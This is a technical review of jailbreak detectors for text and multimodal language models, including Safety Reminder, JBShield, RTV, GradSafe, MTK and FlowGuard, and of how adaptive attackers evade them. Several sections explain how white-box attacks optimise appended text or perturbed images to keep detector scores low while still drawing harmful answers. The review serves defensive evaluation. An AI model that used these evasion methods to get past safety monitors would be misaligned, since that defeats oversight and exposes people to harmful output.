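A check during generation can stop a harmful answer before it is complete. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Safety Reminder* that multimodal models sometimes comply with a harmful request and then add a warning at the end. They counted phrases associated with refusal or danger and found most of them near the beginning or end of an answer. Their list includes "avoid" and "It is important to note", which are also common in harmless answers, so the count may overstate how often a model recognises the harm.

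Their soft prompt has four vectors, or 16,384 numbers in LLaVA, and goes into the middle of the answer. Its hidden state shows whether the answer is becoming harmful, and its presence in the text can turn the answer into a refusal. In the 2025 preprint, the soft prompt and a logistic-regression detector train together on the loss

L_total = L_m + αL_b + βL_cls

- L_m applies to harmful requests. The model receives the request, the beginning of a harmful answer and the soft prompt, and the loss is low if a safe answer is likely to follow.
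- L_b applies to benign requests. The soft prompt interrupts a normal answer, and the loss is low if the model is likely to continue as before.
- L_cls is the cross-entropy of the detector, which classifies the final-layer hidden state at the last of the four vectors.

The constants α and β set the relative weight of the terms.

The version published at the AAAI-26 conference, *SafetyReminder* by Tang, Xin and colleagues, trains the detector first. It learns from 512 text prompts, half of them harmful, and then stays fixed while the soft prompt trains on

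L = L_harmful + L_benign + λL_cls

The first two terms correspond to L_m and L_b. With the detector fixed, the soft prompt can lower L_cls only by moving the hidden state to the correct side of an existing boundary. That boundary comes from text alone, and such boundaries often work poorly for images, so the soft prompt may be correcting for how an image shifts the hidden state.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the effect with 600 pairs of harmful and benign inputs with similar text but different images. In their plots, the hidden states of the two groups are distinct when the answer begins, overlap partway through, and separate again when the soft prompt is present. A detector that reacted only to the user's words could not produce this separation, but the researchers do not report an error rate for the separation.

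During use, the system temporarily adds the soft prompt after every 16 generated tokens. If the detector's score exceeds 0.8, the soft prompt stays and the model continues, ideally with a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes the soft prompt and generation resumes. Up to 16 tokens of a harmful answer can therefore appear before the first check. In the preprint, which used a threshold of 0.9, these checks reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 9% to 11%.

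### Detection accuracy and the fall in attack success

Only the preprint reports the detector's accuracy. Tang and colleagues tested it on 400 harmful and 400 benign prompts from a dataset they do not name. They counted a prompt as flagged if the score passed the threshold at any check. The false positive rates below follow from the precision and TPR they report.

| Protected model | Accuracy | Precision | TPR | FPR |
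|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 98.5% | 14% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 90.2% | 87.3% | 94.2% | 14% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.2% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 10% |

Tang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to repeated checks, since the detector checks a 256-token answer 16 times and each check can raise a false alarm. If the checks were independent, an error rate of 0.9% per check would produce a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Checks on the same answer are probably not independent, so the error rate per check is likely higher than 0.9%. Longer answers would add more checks and more false alarms.

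A false alarm does not necessarily spoil the answer, because L_b trains the model to continue answering after an unnecessary soft prompt. In one example, the system inserted the soft prompt into a description of a dog and a cat, and the model continued the description. This may partly explain why the models' refusal rates on MM-Vet rose by only 1 to 3 percentage points. MM-Vet's questions may also trigger fewer alarms than the 400 benign prompts did.

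Attack success measures the whole system. The next table compares the Safety Reminder with ordinary prompt tuning, which places a soft prompt before the user's request and has no detector. The benchmark figures are averages over FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe.

| Protected model | Attack | No defence | Soft prompt before the request | Safety Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Benchmarks | 76.05% | 3.92% | 3.22% |
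| LLaVA-1.5 | Perturbed images | 94.17% | 61.79% | 3.59% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Benchmarks | 18.24% | 0.25% | 0.32% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Perturbed images | 91.73% | 22.31% | 5.38% |
| Qwen2-VL | Benchmarks | 19.93% | 0.18% | 0.67% |
| Qwen2-VL | Perturbed images | 95.39% | 52.95% | 7.88% |

On the benchmarks, the simpler method, a soft prompt placed before the request, worked as well as the Safety Reminder. It was weaker against perturbed images, which in this test were meant to make the model begin a harmful answer. The soft prompt has to prevent the model from starting that answer, while the Safety Reminder can still intervene after it has started.

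The AAAI version also tested an optimised text attack and a combined attack on text and image. Across six tests, the average attack success rate fell from 76.1% to 5.0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 50.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2-VL. The researchers used LlamaGuard3 both to select the harmful training examples and to judge whether the answers were harmful, so any kinds of harm it misses could affect both the training data and the results.

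Removing parts of the loss shows why good detection does not guarantee a refusal. The results are averages over four attacks on LLaVA-1.5.

| Loss used to train the soft prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 78.4% |
| Detection loss only | 74.7% |
| Generation losses only | 19.7% |
| Both | 6.2% |

When trained with only the detection loss, the soft prompt hardly protected the model. Tang and colleagues suggest that training raised the detector's score without making a refusal more likely. The detector might still have worked well in this version, and an operator could then have protected users by stopping every flagged answer. The paper does not report the detector's accuracy for this version, so readers can't tell whether detection failed too or the model only failed to refuse.

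### Few measurements, and no adaptive attacker

There is little evidence that trained tokens work as multimodal jailbreak detectors. Test-Time Immunization tabulates its detector's error rates only for a text attack on text-only models. Of the two papers, only The Safety Reminder gives such figures for a multimodal model, and they cover 800 prompts at a single threshold, without an AUROC. Both papers used small open models from 2023 and 2024, and neither compared its trained token with RCS or SALLIE.

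Neither project tested an attack designed to get past its detector. In the preprint's test with perturbed images, the attacker had white-box access to the protected model and optimised one image over 1,000 steps, changing each pixel value by at most 32, 64 or 128 out of 255. The attacker optimised the image only to make the model start a harmful answer, without using the detector's score. The optimised attacks in the AAAI version also targeted the model's answer.

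A white-box attacker could optimise an image to keep the detector's score low while still eliciting a harmful answer. The gradients used to train a soft prompt pass through the protected model, and an attacker can compute them back to the image's pixels. This attack would be harder than evading a detector that checks only the input, because the score would have to stay low on the harmful answer itself, and with the Safety Reminder it would have to stay low at every check. How much protection this gives is unknown.

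## What an attacker who knows the detector can do with text: JBShield and GradSafe retested

An attacker who adapts to a detector needs a single input that gets the forbidden answer from the protected model and scores below the detector's threshold. A detector is robust if few of the inputs available to the attacker do both. Which inputs are available depends on the attacker's access and budget, and on how much of the input they can change.

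A detector that flags 99% of a set of fixed attacks misses 1%, and an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt got the model to answer and had an independent 1% chance of evading the detector, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who knows the detector can do better by searching for inputs it misses.

Meeting one condition makes the other harder if the detector measures something an attack needs in order to work, because removing it makes the attack fail. If the detector instead measures something that only tends to accompany known attacks, such as odd wording, the attacker can remove it with little effect on the attack.

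### Ten detectors for perturbed images

Researchers first met this problem in image classification, where the attacker wants a wrong label instead of a forbidden answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know a detector was present. The second knew everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knew how the defender had trained it, but had to develop the attack on a substitute detector trained on separate data.

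The fully informed attacker got past all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Detectors that relied on an additional neural network were the least effective. One of these caught 98% of perturbed digits when the attack ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to the detector, every attack succeeded, and the average size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

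The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the outputs varied. It caught 60% of the inputs in the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner traced this to a poorly chosen search objective, and with a better one, 98% of attacks succeeded. The first attack alone would have made the detector look fairly robust, so an adaptive test gives only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve.

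They also asked researchers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting perturbed images is not much easier than classifying them correctly, if computing time is unlimited. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier.

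A classifier that can reject inputs is robust up to a distance ε around a clean input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within ε of x. The theorem shows how to turn such a classifier into one that cannot reject inputs and is robust up to ε/2.

The new classifier receives a perturbed input x̂, at most ε/2 from x. If the original classifier accepts x̂, the new one returns the same label. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of x̂ for any input x′ that the original accepts. The search must find one, because x itself is in range. By the triangle inequality,

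d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is close enough to x that the original classifier must have labelled it correctly.

The search would take far too long in practice, so Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. Suppose a detector for small photographs is reported to have 90% robust accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel by 8 out of 255. This implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4 out of 255 exists, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. The extra computation would not easily explain the gap, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack data more than computing power, and the construction adds no data. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any known.

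The theorem does not show that detection is impossible, and it applies poorly to jailbreak attempts. It requires a measure of distance between inputs and a correct label that stays the same within a given distance. Images with a limit on pixel changes nearly meet both requirements, but text does not, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless and an attacker may rewrite the whole prompt. The theorem also treats rejecting a clean input as an error, whereas many jailbreak detectors are meant to flag a plainly worded harmful request. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well a text detector withstands an attacker.

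### How JBShield decides

Published defences for language models have often failed once someone tested them adaptively. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, give a detailed example.

JBShield is a text detector from 2025 that uses last-token hidden states. It needs about 30 examples each of harmless prompts, openly harmful prompts and jailbreak attempts, from which it derives two directions. The toxic direction points from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, and the jailbreak direction points from openly harmful prompts towards jailbreak attempts. JBShield measures each at the layer where the two groups differ most. Its scores for a hidden state h are

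s_toxic = cos(h − μ_harmless, v_toxic)

s_jailbreak = cos(h − μ_harmful, v_jailbreak)

where each μ is the average hidden state of a group and each v is a direction. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. An openly harmful request should have a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, so it passes, and the model has to refuse it unaided.

Requiring both scores should reduce false alarms, but an attacker then has to lower only one of them. Derya and Sunar identify this rule as the main weakness. The jailbreak direction also depends on the type of attack, so the operator has to know in advance which type to expect. The retest gave JBShield this advantage by calibrating it on GCG, the standard automated text search that the new attacks build on.

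### The retest

JBShield's developers had already tested it against an adaptive attack and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B. According to Derya and Sunar, however, the developers did not describe the attack in detail or release an implementation.

Derya and Sunar ran their own attacks on the same model, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacker had white-box access to the model and the detector, could add text to each request, and had up to 600 search steps per request. An attempt succeeded if JBShield did not flag the input and an automated judge rated the model's answer unsafe. The last column below counts a request as a failure if the search produced no candidate input.

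| What the attack targeted | Requests with a candidate input | Success among candidates | Success among all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals | 98 | 6.1% | 6% |
| The detector | 94 | 50.0% | 47% |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47% |

JBShield caught most of the inputs that targeted only the model's refusals. In another version of the detector-only attack, every input passed the detector, but none got a harmful answer from the model. An attacker can therefore evade the detector or overcome the model's refusals and still fail.

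Derya and Sunar conclude that targeting both works best, but the last column does not support this. The attack on both had a higher success rate only because it produced fewer candidates. Each attack succeeded on nearly half of the requests, far above the reported 0%.

In the strongest setting, the toxic score fell below its threshold on all 88 candidates, while the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are above their thresholds, so it flagged none of them.

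After JBShield was recalibrated with 10 to 50 examples per group, the success rate among candidates was still between 43.6% and 64.1%, and more examples did not reliably lower it. The JBShield component that shifts the model's hidden states to encourage a refusal reduced the success rate from 53.4% to 30.7%.

### RTV, the proposed replacement

Derya and Sunar's own detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses the hidden states of the last five tokens at three layers. It computes the cosine similarity between each of these 15 hidden states and the refusal direction for its layer. They call the resulting 15 numbers a fingerprint.

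RTV learns the average and covariance of the fingerprints from 100 harmless prompts, and does the same for 100 openly harmful ones. It needs no jailbreak attempts. The score of a new prompt is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer group:

M = min(D_harmless, D_harmful)

Unlike RCS, RTV flags inputs that resemble neither group, so it lets openly harmful requests pass, as JBShield does.

RTV's AUROC was 0.99 against the attack that had beaten JBShield. It caught all 164 test inputs at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at 1%. However, the harmless prompts for calibration and testing both came from Alpaca, so the test does not show whether RTV would mistake harmless prompts on unfamiliar subjects for attacks, as JailDAM does.

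RTV caught every input from five of nine fixed attacks, but only 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR, compared with 97% and 77% for JBShield. PAIR uses a language model to write fluent prompts, and Derya and Sunar suggest that these prompts produce hidden states resembling those of harmless prompts.

Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its directions, statistics and threshold. The better of their two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 514.5 steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. The test used only 100 requests, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 14%.

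The factor of 13 is probably too high. The attack on JBShield took 39.6 steps on average, but its search produced no candidate for 12 of the 100 requests. If those 12 searches each used all 600 steps, they would add 72 steps to the average over all 100 requests, so the reported average must exclude them. Including them would raise the average to about 107 steps and lower the factor to about five.

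An attacker might also achieve more than 7%. RTV missed 42% of PAIR's prompts, even though PAIR did not take RTV into account. The paper does not report how many of the missed prompts obtained a harmful answer, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but a fluent attack might do better than the adaptive ones.

### Whether evading RTV spoils the attack

Derya and Sunar argue that RTV resists attack because the attacker's two aims push the hidden state at one of the monitored layers in opposite directions. The attacker must suppress the model's refusal to get an answer, which changes how the hidden state lines up with the refusal direction. But to pass RTV as a harmless prompt, the input must line up with that direction as harmless prompts do.

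The paper's definitions and measurements don't fit this account well. The paper defines the refusal direction as pointing from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, so harmful prompts should align with it more closely, but the reported measurements have the opposite signs. Whichever sign is correct, making a harmful request resemble harmless prompts along this direction should make a refusal less likely, because the model normally answers harmless prompts. The aims would then agree, at least at that layer.

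The results also give little direct evidence that passing RTV tends to restore the refusal. If it did, some inputs would probably have passed RTV and then failed to obtain a harmful answer, but every input that passed also obtained one. There were only 11 such inputs across the two attacks.

Another explanation is that the search is difficult. The attacker must control 15 related numbers by choosing whole tokens, and later layers transform whatever the attacker achieves at earlier ones. Inputs from the original attack lay between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 18 but had moved towards the harmful group by layer 32. A better search might overcome this difficulty, but it could not remove a real conflict. Testing an attack that tries only to pass RTV, whatever the model answers, could separate the two explanations. If that attack also failed, the search would be the obstacle.

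Derya and Sunar tested their own defence, RTV, on one model, with attacks that add text. They acknowledge that other researchers have evaded Mahalanobis detectors by changing a model's input embeddings directly, and that RTV has not been tested against such an attack. Users of a text model can't normally change its embeddings directly, but an attacker who supplies an image has somewhat similar freedom.

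### How GradSafe works, and how it failed

GradSafe, a common baseline in tests on fixed attacks, uses gradients in place of hidden states. It pairs the prompt with a target answer and calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the probability of that answer. Known harmful prompts produce similar gradients in certain parts of the model. GradSafe therefore stores a reference gradient for each of these parts and scores a new prompt x by the average similarity:

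score(x) = (1/n) × Σ cos(gₚ(x), gₚ_ref)

Here gₚ(x) is the prompt's gradient for part p, gₚ_ref is the reference, and n is the number of parts. A high score suggests a harmful prompt.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang group that developed MMAligner) attacked four detectors: GradSafe; HiddenDetect; HSF, a small classifier on final-layer hidden states; and SaP, which learns the boundaries of a safe region at one layer. The attacker had white-box access to both the model and the detector and could add text to the request. Each detector's threshold allowed 5% false positives on 200 benign prompts.

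The table also includes manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK), the detector that Zhang and colleagues propose. The table's second column shows how well each detector catches ordinary GCG attacks, which were not designed to evade it.

| Detector | Ordinary attacks flagged, Llama 2 | Adaptive attacks flagged, Llama 2 | Attack success, Llama 2 | Adaptive attacks flagged, Vicuna | Attack success, Vicuna |
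|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

On Vicuna, none of the four existing detectors caught any adaptive attacks, so the only attempts that failed were those the model refused. GradSafe did somewhat better on Llama 2, but half of the attempts still succeeded. It computes its score from gradients across many parts of the model, but this made it little harder to evade than detectors that monitor a single layer.

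Zhang and colleagues calculate attack success by multiplying the share of inputs that got an answer by the share that passed the detector. The product is exact only if getting an answer and passing the detector are independent, or if the team measured detection only on inputs that got an answer. Otherwise, GradSafe's 50% on Llama 2 could be between 45% and 57%, which would not change the conclusion. MTK's 17% could be between 0% and 24%.

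### MTK: ranks instead of distances

MTK stores the last-token hidden states of 800 benign and 800 openly harmful prompts at every layer, and needs no jailbreak attempts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from a new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. For example, if it used only the two nearest benign prompts, and the five nearest prompts overall were harmful, harmful, benign, harmful and benign, it would average ranks 3 and 5 to get 4.

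The result is a list with one number per layer. A benign prompt should have low numbers throughout because other benign prompts surround it at every layer. According to Zhang and colleagues, a jailbreak attempt tends to resemble harmful requests at some layers and benign ones at others. An isolation forest learns what benign lists look like and flags unusual ones. It splits the data at random many times and counts an input as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The overall design resembles that of Learning to Detect.

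A rank changes in jumps, so an attacker can't follow its gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested three attacks that optimised smooth substitutes for the ranks. They ran these at nine balances between obtaining an answer and evading MTK. The highest estimated success rate on Llama 2 was 19%, slightly above the 17% in their main comparison.

In one of these attacks, putting more emphasis on evasion made inputs less likely to be flagged but also less likely to obtain an answer. Between the least and most emphasis, the share MTK flagged fell from 80% to 29%, and the share that obtained an answer fell from 62% to 21%. The estimated success rate rose only slightly, from 12% to 15%.

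This result is encouraging, but it depends on good substitutes. The most resistant detector Carlini and Wagner tested also seemed robust until they found a better objective. Zhang and colleagues designed both MTK and the attacks on it, and accept that a stronger attack might keep a harmful request close to benign prompts at every layer.

The adaptive results also apply only to a threshold that allows 5% false positives. Even with ordinary GCG attacks, MTK detected 74% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 19% at 0.1%. MTK flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, but a quarter of its stored benign examples came from the same dataset as those prompts.

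Zhang and colleagues also adapted MTK to images by storing examples that combine images with text. On three sets of fixed attacks, its average AUROC was 94.0% on LLaVA-1.6 and 92.4% on Qwen-VL-Chat, compared with 92.8% and 87.8% for HiddenDetect. They ran adaptive attacks only on text-only models, so they did not measure how well MTK resists an attacker who can also optimise an image.

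## What an attacker can do with images: FlowGuard and a detector tested at rising attack strength

JBShield failed against an attacker who could only add text. An attacker who supplies an image must still get a forbidden answer while keeping the detector's score below the threshold, but can change far more of the input, and in much smaller steps.

Researchers limit these changes with a perturbation budget, usually written as a fraction of 255. Under a budget of 16/255, each colour value in the image can change by at most 16 on its scale from 0 to 255. A 336-by-336-pixel image has 338,688 colour values, three per pixel, and each can take up to 33 levels within the budget, so the number of permitted images has more than 500,000 digits. By comparison, the number of 20-token strings from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 91 digits.

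Small changes to many colour values also add up. Suppose moving any one value across its full range changes a detector's score by only 0.0001. If an attacker moves all 338,688 values by 8/255 of that range, each in the direction that lowers the score, the total change is about 1.06, enough to cross a scale from 0 to 1.

An attacker cannot change text this gradually, because each edit replaces a whole token and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) lists budgets for both kinds of attack. Its text search compared 256 candidates at each of 500 steps, whereas an image attack can adjust every colour value in one step.

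An attacker can change an image more freely than text, but this did not lead to more harmful answers in one test on LLaVA-1.5 without a defence. Two attacks that changed only pixels obtained harmful answers 51% and 56% of the time, about the same as three text attacks (52% to 58%). The extra freedom should matter more when the attacker also has to evade a detector.

### FlowGuard: predictions with and without the image

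Yeon and colleagues developed a detector called FlowGuard. It relies on the idea that the text and image in an ordinary question lead to compatible predictions, while an attack disrupts this relationship. FlowGuard runs the protected model on the text alone, on the image with a neutral request to describe it, and on the actual input with both. Each run gives a probability for every possible first token of the answer. FlowGuard reduces these three distributions to four numbers:

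- Image influence = D(P_both ‖ P_text)
- Text influence = D(P_both ‖ P_image)
- Agreement = 1 − JSD(P_text, P_image)
- Synergy = ½ [H(P_text) + H(P_image)] − H(P_both)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q). It is large when the combined input gives high probability to tokens that were unlikely given the text or image alone. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. H is entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. Synergy is therefore positive when combining the text and image makes the prediction more certain.

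The table shows how this works with a vocabulary of two tokens, using logarithms to base 2.

| Input | Text alone | Image alone | Both | Image influence | Text influence | Agreement | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image settles the question | 50/50 | 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Image and text conflict | 90/10 | 10/90 | 50/50 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.47 | −0.53 |

An isolation forest, the method MTK also uses, learns what benign sets of four numbers look like from 10,000 ordinary image questions in the VQAv2 dataset. Its score is

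s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of random splits needed to isolate the input and c is the number expected for random data. FlowGuard flags inputs that score above 0.5, which are those that take fewer than c splits. An input isolated in half that number scores 0.71.

FlowGuard needs no hidden states, so it can protect some commercial models. On GPT-4.1-mini, which revealed only the 20 most likely tokens, average attack success with FlowGuard was 10.4%, compared with about 9% on LLaVA-1.5. But its three forward passes take about 1.3 seconds per input, so it is slower than detectors that reuse a single pass.

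### FlowGuard's results on fixed attacks

The table gives attack success on LLaVA-1.5 with requests from MM-SafetyBench. Blocked inputs count as failed attacks. Llama Guard 4 is a separate guard model with 12 billion parameters.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard | FlowGuard AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, text | 58.4% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 0.901 |
| PAIR, text | 53.4% | 6.5% | 11.8% | 0.918 |
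| FigStep, typographic image | 84.0% | 4.1% | 7.2% | 0.948 |
| VAJM, perturbed image | 51.0% | 11.5% | 6.1% | 0.954 |
| UMK, image and text | 96.0% | 11.5% | 8.7% | 0.937 |
| Colour cipher, image and text | 94.8% | 20.2% | 9.1% | 0.933 |

These figures understate the difference between attacks, because some attempts would have failed even without FlowGuard. Of the attempts that succeed on the undefended model, about 24% of many-shot attempts and about 9% of UMK attempts still succeed with FlowGuard. Yeon and colleagues acknowledge FlowGuard's weakness against text attacks and suggest adding a text defence.

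At the default threshold, the reported false positive rate is 2.4% on VQAv2 and two unfamiliar sources, VizWiz and MOSSBench (a set of harmless requests that sound sensitive). Testing on unfamiliar sources avoids the main flaw in JailDAM's original test. However, the model's accuracy on these sets also fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Blocking a question lowers accuracy only if the model would have answered it correctly, so the two figures match only if the model would have answered nearly every blocked question correctly. On VizWiz, the undefended model was right only 56% of the time. If the blocked questions there were typical, the false positive rate was about 4.3%.

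The threshold comparison is also inconsistent. Average attack success was 8.2% at the default threshold but 9.5% at a setting that flagged more benign inputs (5.2%). On the same scores, a threshold that flags more benign inputs cannot flag fewer attacks. The results must come from different forests or different inputs, or include an error, so they do not show that the default offers a better trade-off.

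Training only on benign inputs helped FlowGuard generalise. A classifier trained on the same four numbers, but with labelled attacks from MM-SafetyBench, had an AUROC of 0.982 on that source but 0.612 and 0.558 on two others, where FlowGuard's forest scored 0.878 and 0.885. Hua and colleagues found that malicious examples improved detection, but they used attacks from several sources.

### The white-box test at four stealth settings

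Yeon and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how FlowGuard worked and could compute gradients through the protected model. Like MTK's ranks, the forest's score has no useful gradient, so the attacker instead tried to reduce the distance between the input's four numbers and the benign average. A setting called λ determined how much weight the attack gave to this goal.

The last column below is calculated from the AUROC and the reported false positive rate of 2.4%, and is not in the paper. By the same reasoning as for the RCS limit, a detector with a true positive rate of t at a false positive rate of f must have an AUROC of at least t(1 − f). So t is at most AUROC / (1 − f), and at least 1 − AUROC / (1 − f) of the attacks must pass.

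| λ | Harmful answers | Anomaly score | AUROC | Least possible share passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 | 6% |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 | 20% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 | 47% |

At λ = 10, FlowGuard performs close to chance (AUROC 0.518), but the attack has also stopped working. At most 6.8% of attempts could both pass the detector and get a harmful answer, so the AUROC alone doesn't show that FlowGuard failed. Undefended LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 37% to 40% of plainly worded requests. If this test used the same model, an attacker would have had more success with plain requests to the undefended model than with this attack on the defended one.

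The paper labels the result at λ = 1 "Detected", which is too strong. The anomaly score of 0.61 is above the threshold, but if the false positive rate was 2.4%, at least a fifth of the inputs must have passed the detector. The harmful-answer column appears to count answers before blocking, since it reaches 94.5% when the anomaly score is far above the threshold. The actual success rate at λ = 1 could therefore be anywhere from zero to 42.1%. If passing the detector and getting a harmful answer were independent, it would be at least 8.4%.

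The paper does not give the pixel budget for this test. In its fixed attacks, the image budgets were 4/255 and 16/255.

### Is the trade-off structural?

Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attacker can achieve "stealth or success, but not both at once", because of how multimodal models work. They argue that the attacker must move the combined prediction away from the text-only prediction to get a harmful answer, and FlowGuard measures that shift. Moving the combined prediction back to avoid detection should restore the refusal.

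This argument is strongest when the model would refuse the text alone and the image overcomes that refusal. It is weaker when the text alone can produce a harmful answer, because the combined prediction can then match the text-only prediction and still be harmful. FlowGuard's higher miss rate on text attacks is consistent with this weakness. The argument also depends on the harm affecting the first token. When Yeon and colleagues monitored three tokens, they caught 2.1% of the attacks that had evaded the first-token version.

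The test cannot show that stealth and success are incompatible, because the attacker pursued a harder goal than necessary. FlowGuard accepts a region of benign behaviour, but the stand-in rewarded closeness to a single point, the average. It also weighted differences in all four numbers equally, although agreement ranges only from 0 to 1 and the two influence measures have no upper limit. Much of the optimisation could therefore have gone into changes that hardly affected the forest's score.

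The paper also reports no results between λ = 1 and λ = 10, although the anomaly score crosses the threshold and harmful answers fall from 42.1% to 6.8% over that range. MTK's developers tested nine balances between the two aims.

Every increase in stealth reduced the number of harmful answers this attacker obtained. The results don't show how much of that loss the attacker could have avoided with a better stand-in.

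In another experiment, the researchers optimised text and images separately to make the model begin its answer in the same way, then combined them. They used 200 requests, with an image budget of 4/255 and 20 added tokens. Without a defence, 86.4% of the attacks succeeded, and with FlowGuard 11.2% did. Average synergy was −0.31 for these attacks and 0.42 for benign inputs. This simple way around the detector mostly failed, but neither half of the attack was optimised against FlowGuard's four numbers.

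### A CLIP detector that controls three responses

In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that include harmful example exchanges in the prompt, with text, images or both. They measured attack success after the defence had acted and varied the perturbation budget directly. This group is different from the Zhang and colleagues who developed MMAligner and the Zhang and colleagues who developed MTK.

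Their detector is a binary classifier built on CLIP, separate from the protected model. It learned from 520 harmful inputs written by GPT-5 and 520 benign questions from OK-VQA, an existing dataset. It gives each input a score u between 0 and 1, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

- Below the lower threshold, the input goes to the model unchanged.
- Between the thresholds, the system adds five benign examples before the request to encourage a safe answer.
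- Above the upper threshold, the system can refuse directly.

A small network learns the thresholds while the detector and protected model stay fixed. A hard threshold provides no useful gradient, so training replaces the middle range with a smooth function:

g(u) = σ(10(u − τ_low)) × σ(10(τ_high − u))

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the thresholds were 0.3 and 0.7, g would be 0.78 for a score of 0.5 and 0.12 for a score of 0.1 or 0.9. Training balances useful answers to benign questions against safe answers to harmful ones. After training, the system uses hard thresholds.

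Zhang and colleagues also tested the detector with a single threshold on equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs.

| Threshold | Harmful inputs missed | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 12.7% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.6 | 6.3% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 19.7% | 0% |

One language model wrote all the harmful training inputs and none of the benign ones, so the detector could learn to recognise that model's writing style rather than harmful content. The paper does not name the sources of this test set, so it is unclear whether recognising the style would be enough to do well on it.

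In image attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B, the detector scored only 0.3% of harmful inputs below the lower threshold, but 25.6% of all attempts still succeeded. The system refused 25.1% of the inputs and added benign examples to 74.6%. Nearly all the successful attacks must have been inputs that the detector flagged as risky but the added examples failed to make safe. Refusing every input above the lower threshold would have stopped them, but the paper does not report how many benign inputs this would block.

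On Qwen3-VL-4B, the defence increased the average time per input from 0.96 to 1.11 seconds and lowered the average score on ordinary tasks from 69.3 to 69.0.

### Attack success as the budget grows

The adaptive attacker tried to lower the detector's score while still obtaining a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues call the attack black-box but do not say how many queries it used or whether the attacker could see the detector's scores. The table shows success rates for image attacks. The "no defence" column gives rates for the ordinary attack, which was not adapted to the detector.

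| Protected model | No defence | Budget 0 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 16, hardened detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.6% | 33.9% | 42.1% | 49.8% | 56.6% | 61.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.9% | 31.6% | 39.7% | 46.7% | 53.6% | 59.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 25.6% | 32.2% | 38.2% | 43.7% | 46.8% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 51.9% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 36.7% | 42.4% | 46.4% | 39.8% |
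| Kimi-VL-A3B | 51.3% | 24.5% | 31.0% | 37.2% | 43.1% | 47.3% | 40.5% |

Even at a budget of 0, the images are already altered, since the figures match those for the ordinary attack against the defence, which changes pixels by up to 16/255. The budget in the table therefore seems to apply to further changes aimed at the detector, presumably also in units of 1/255. The paper does not say whether the two budgets add together.

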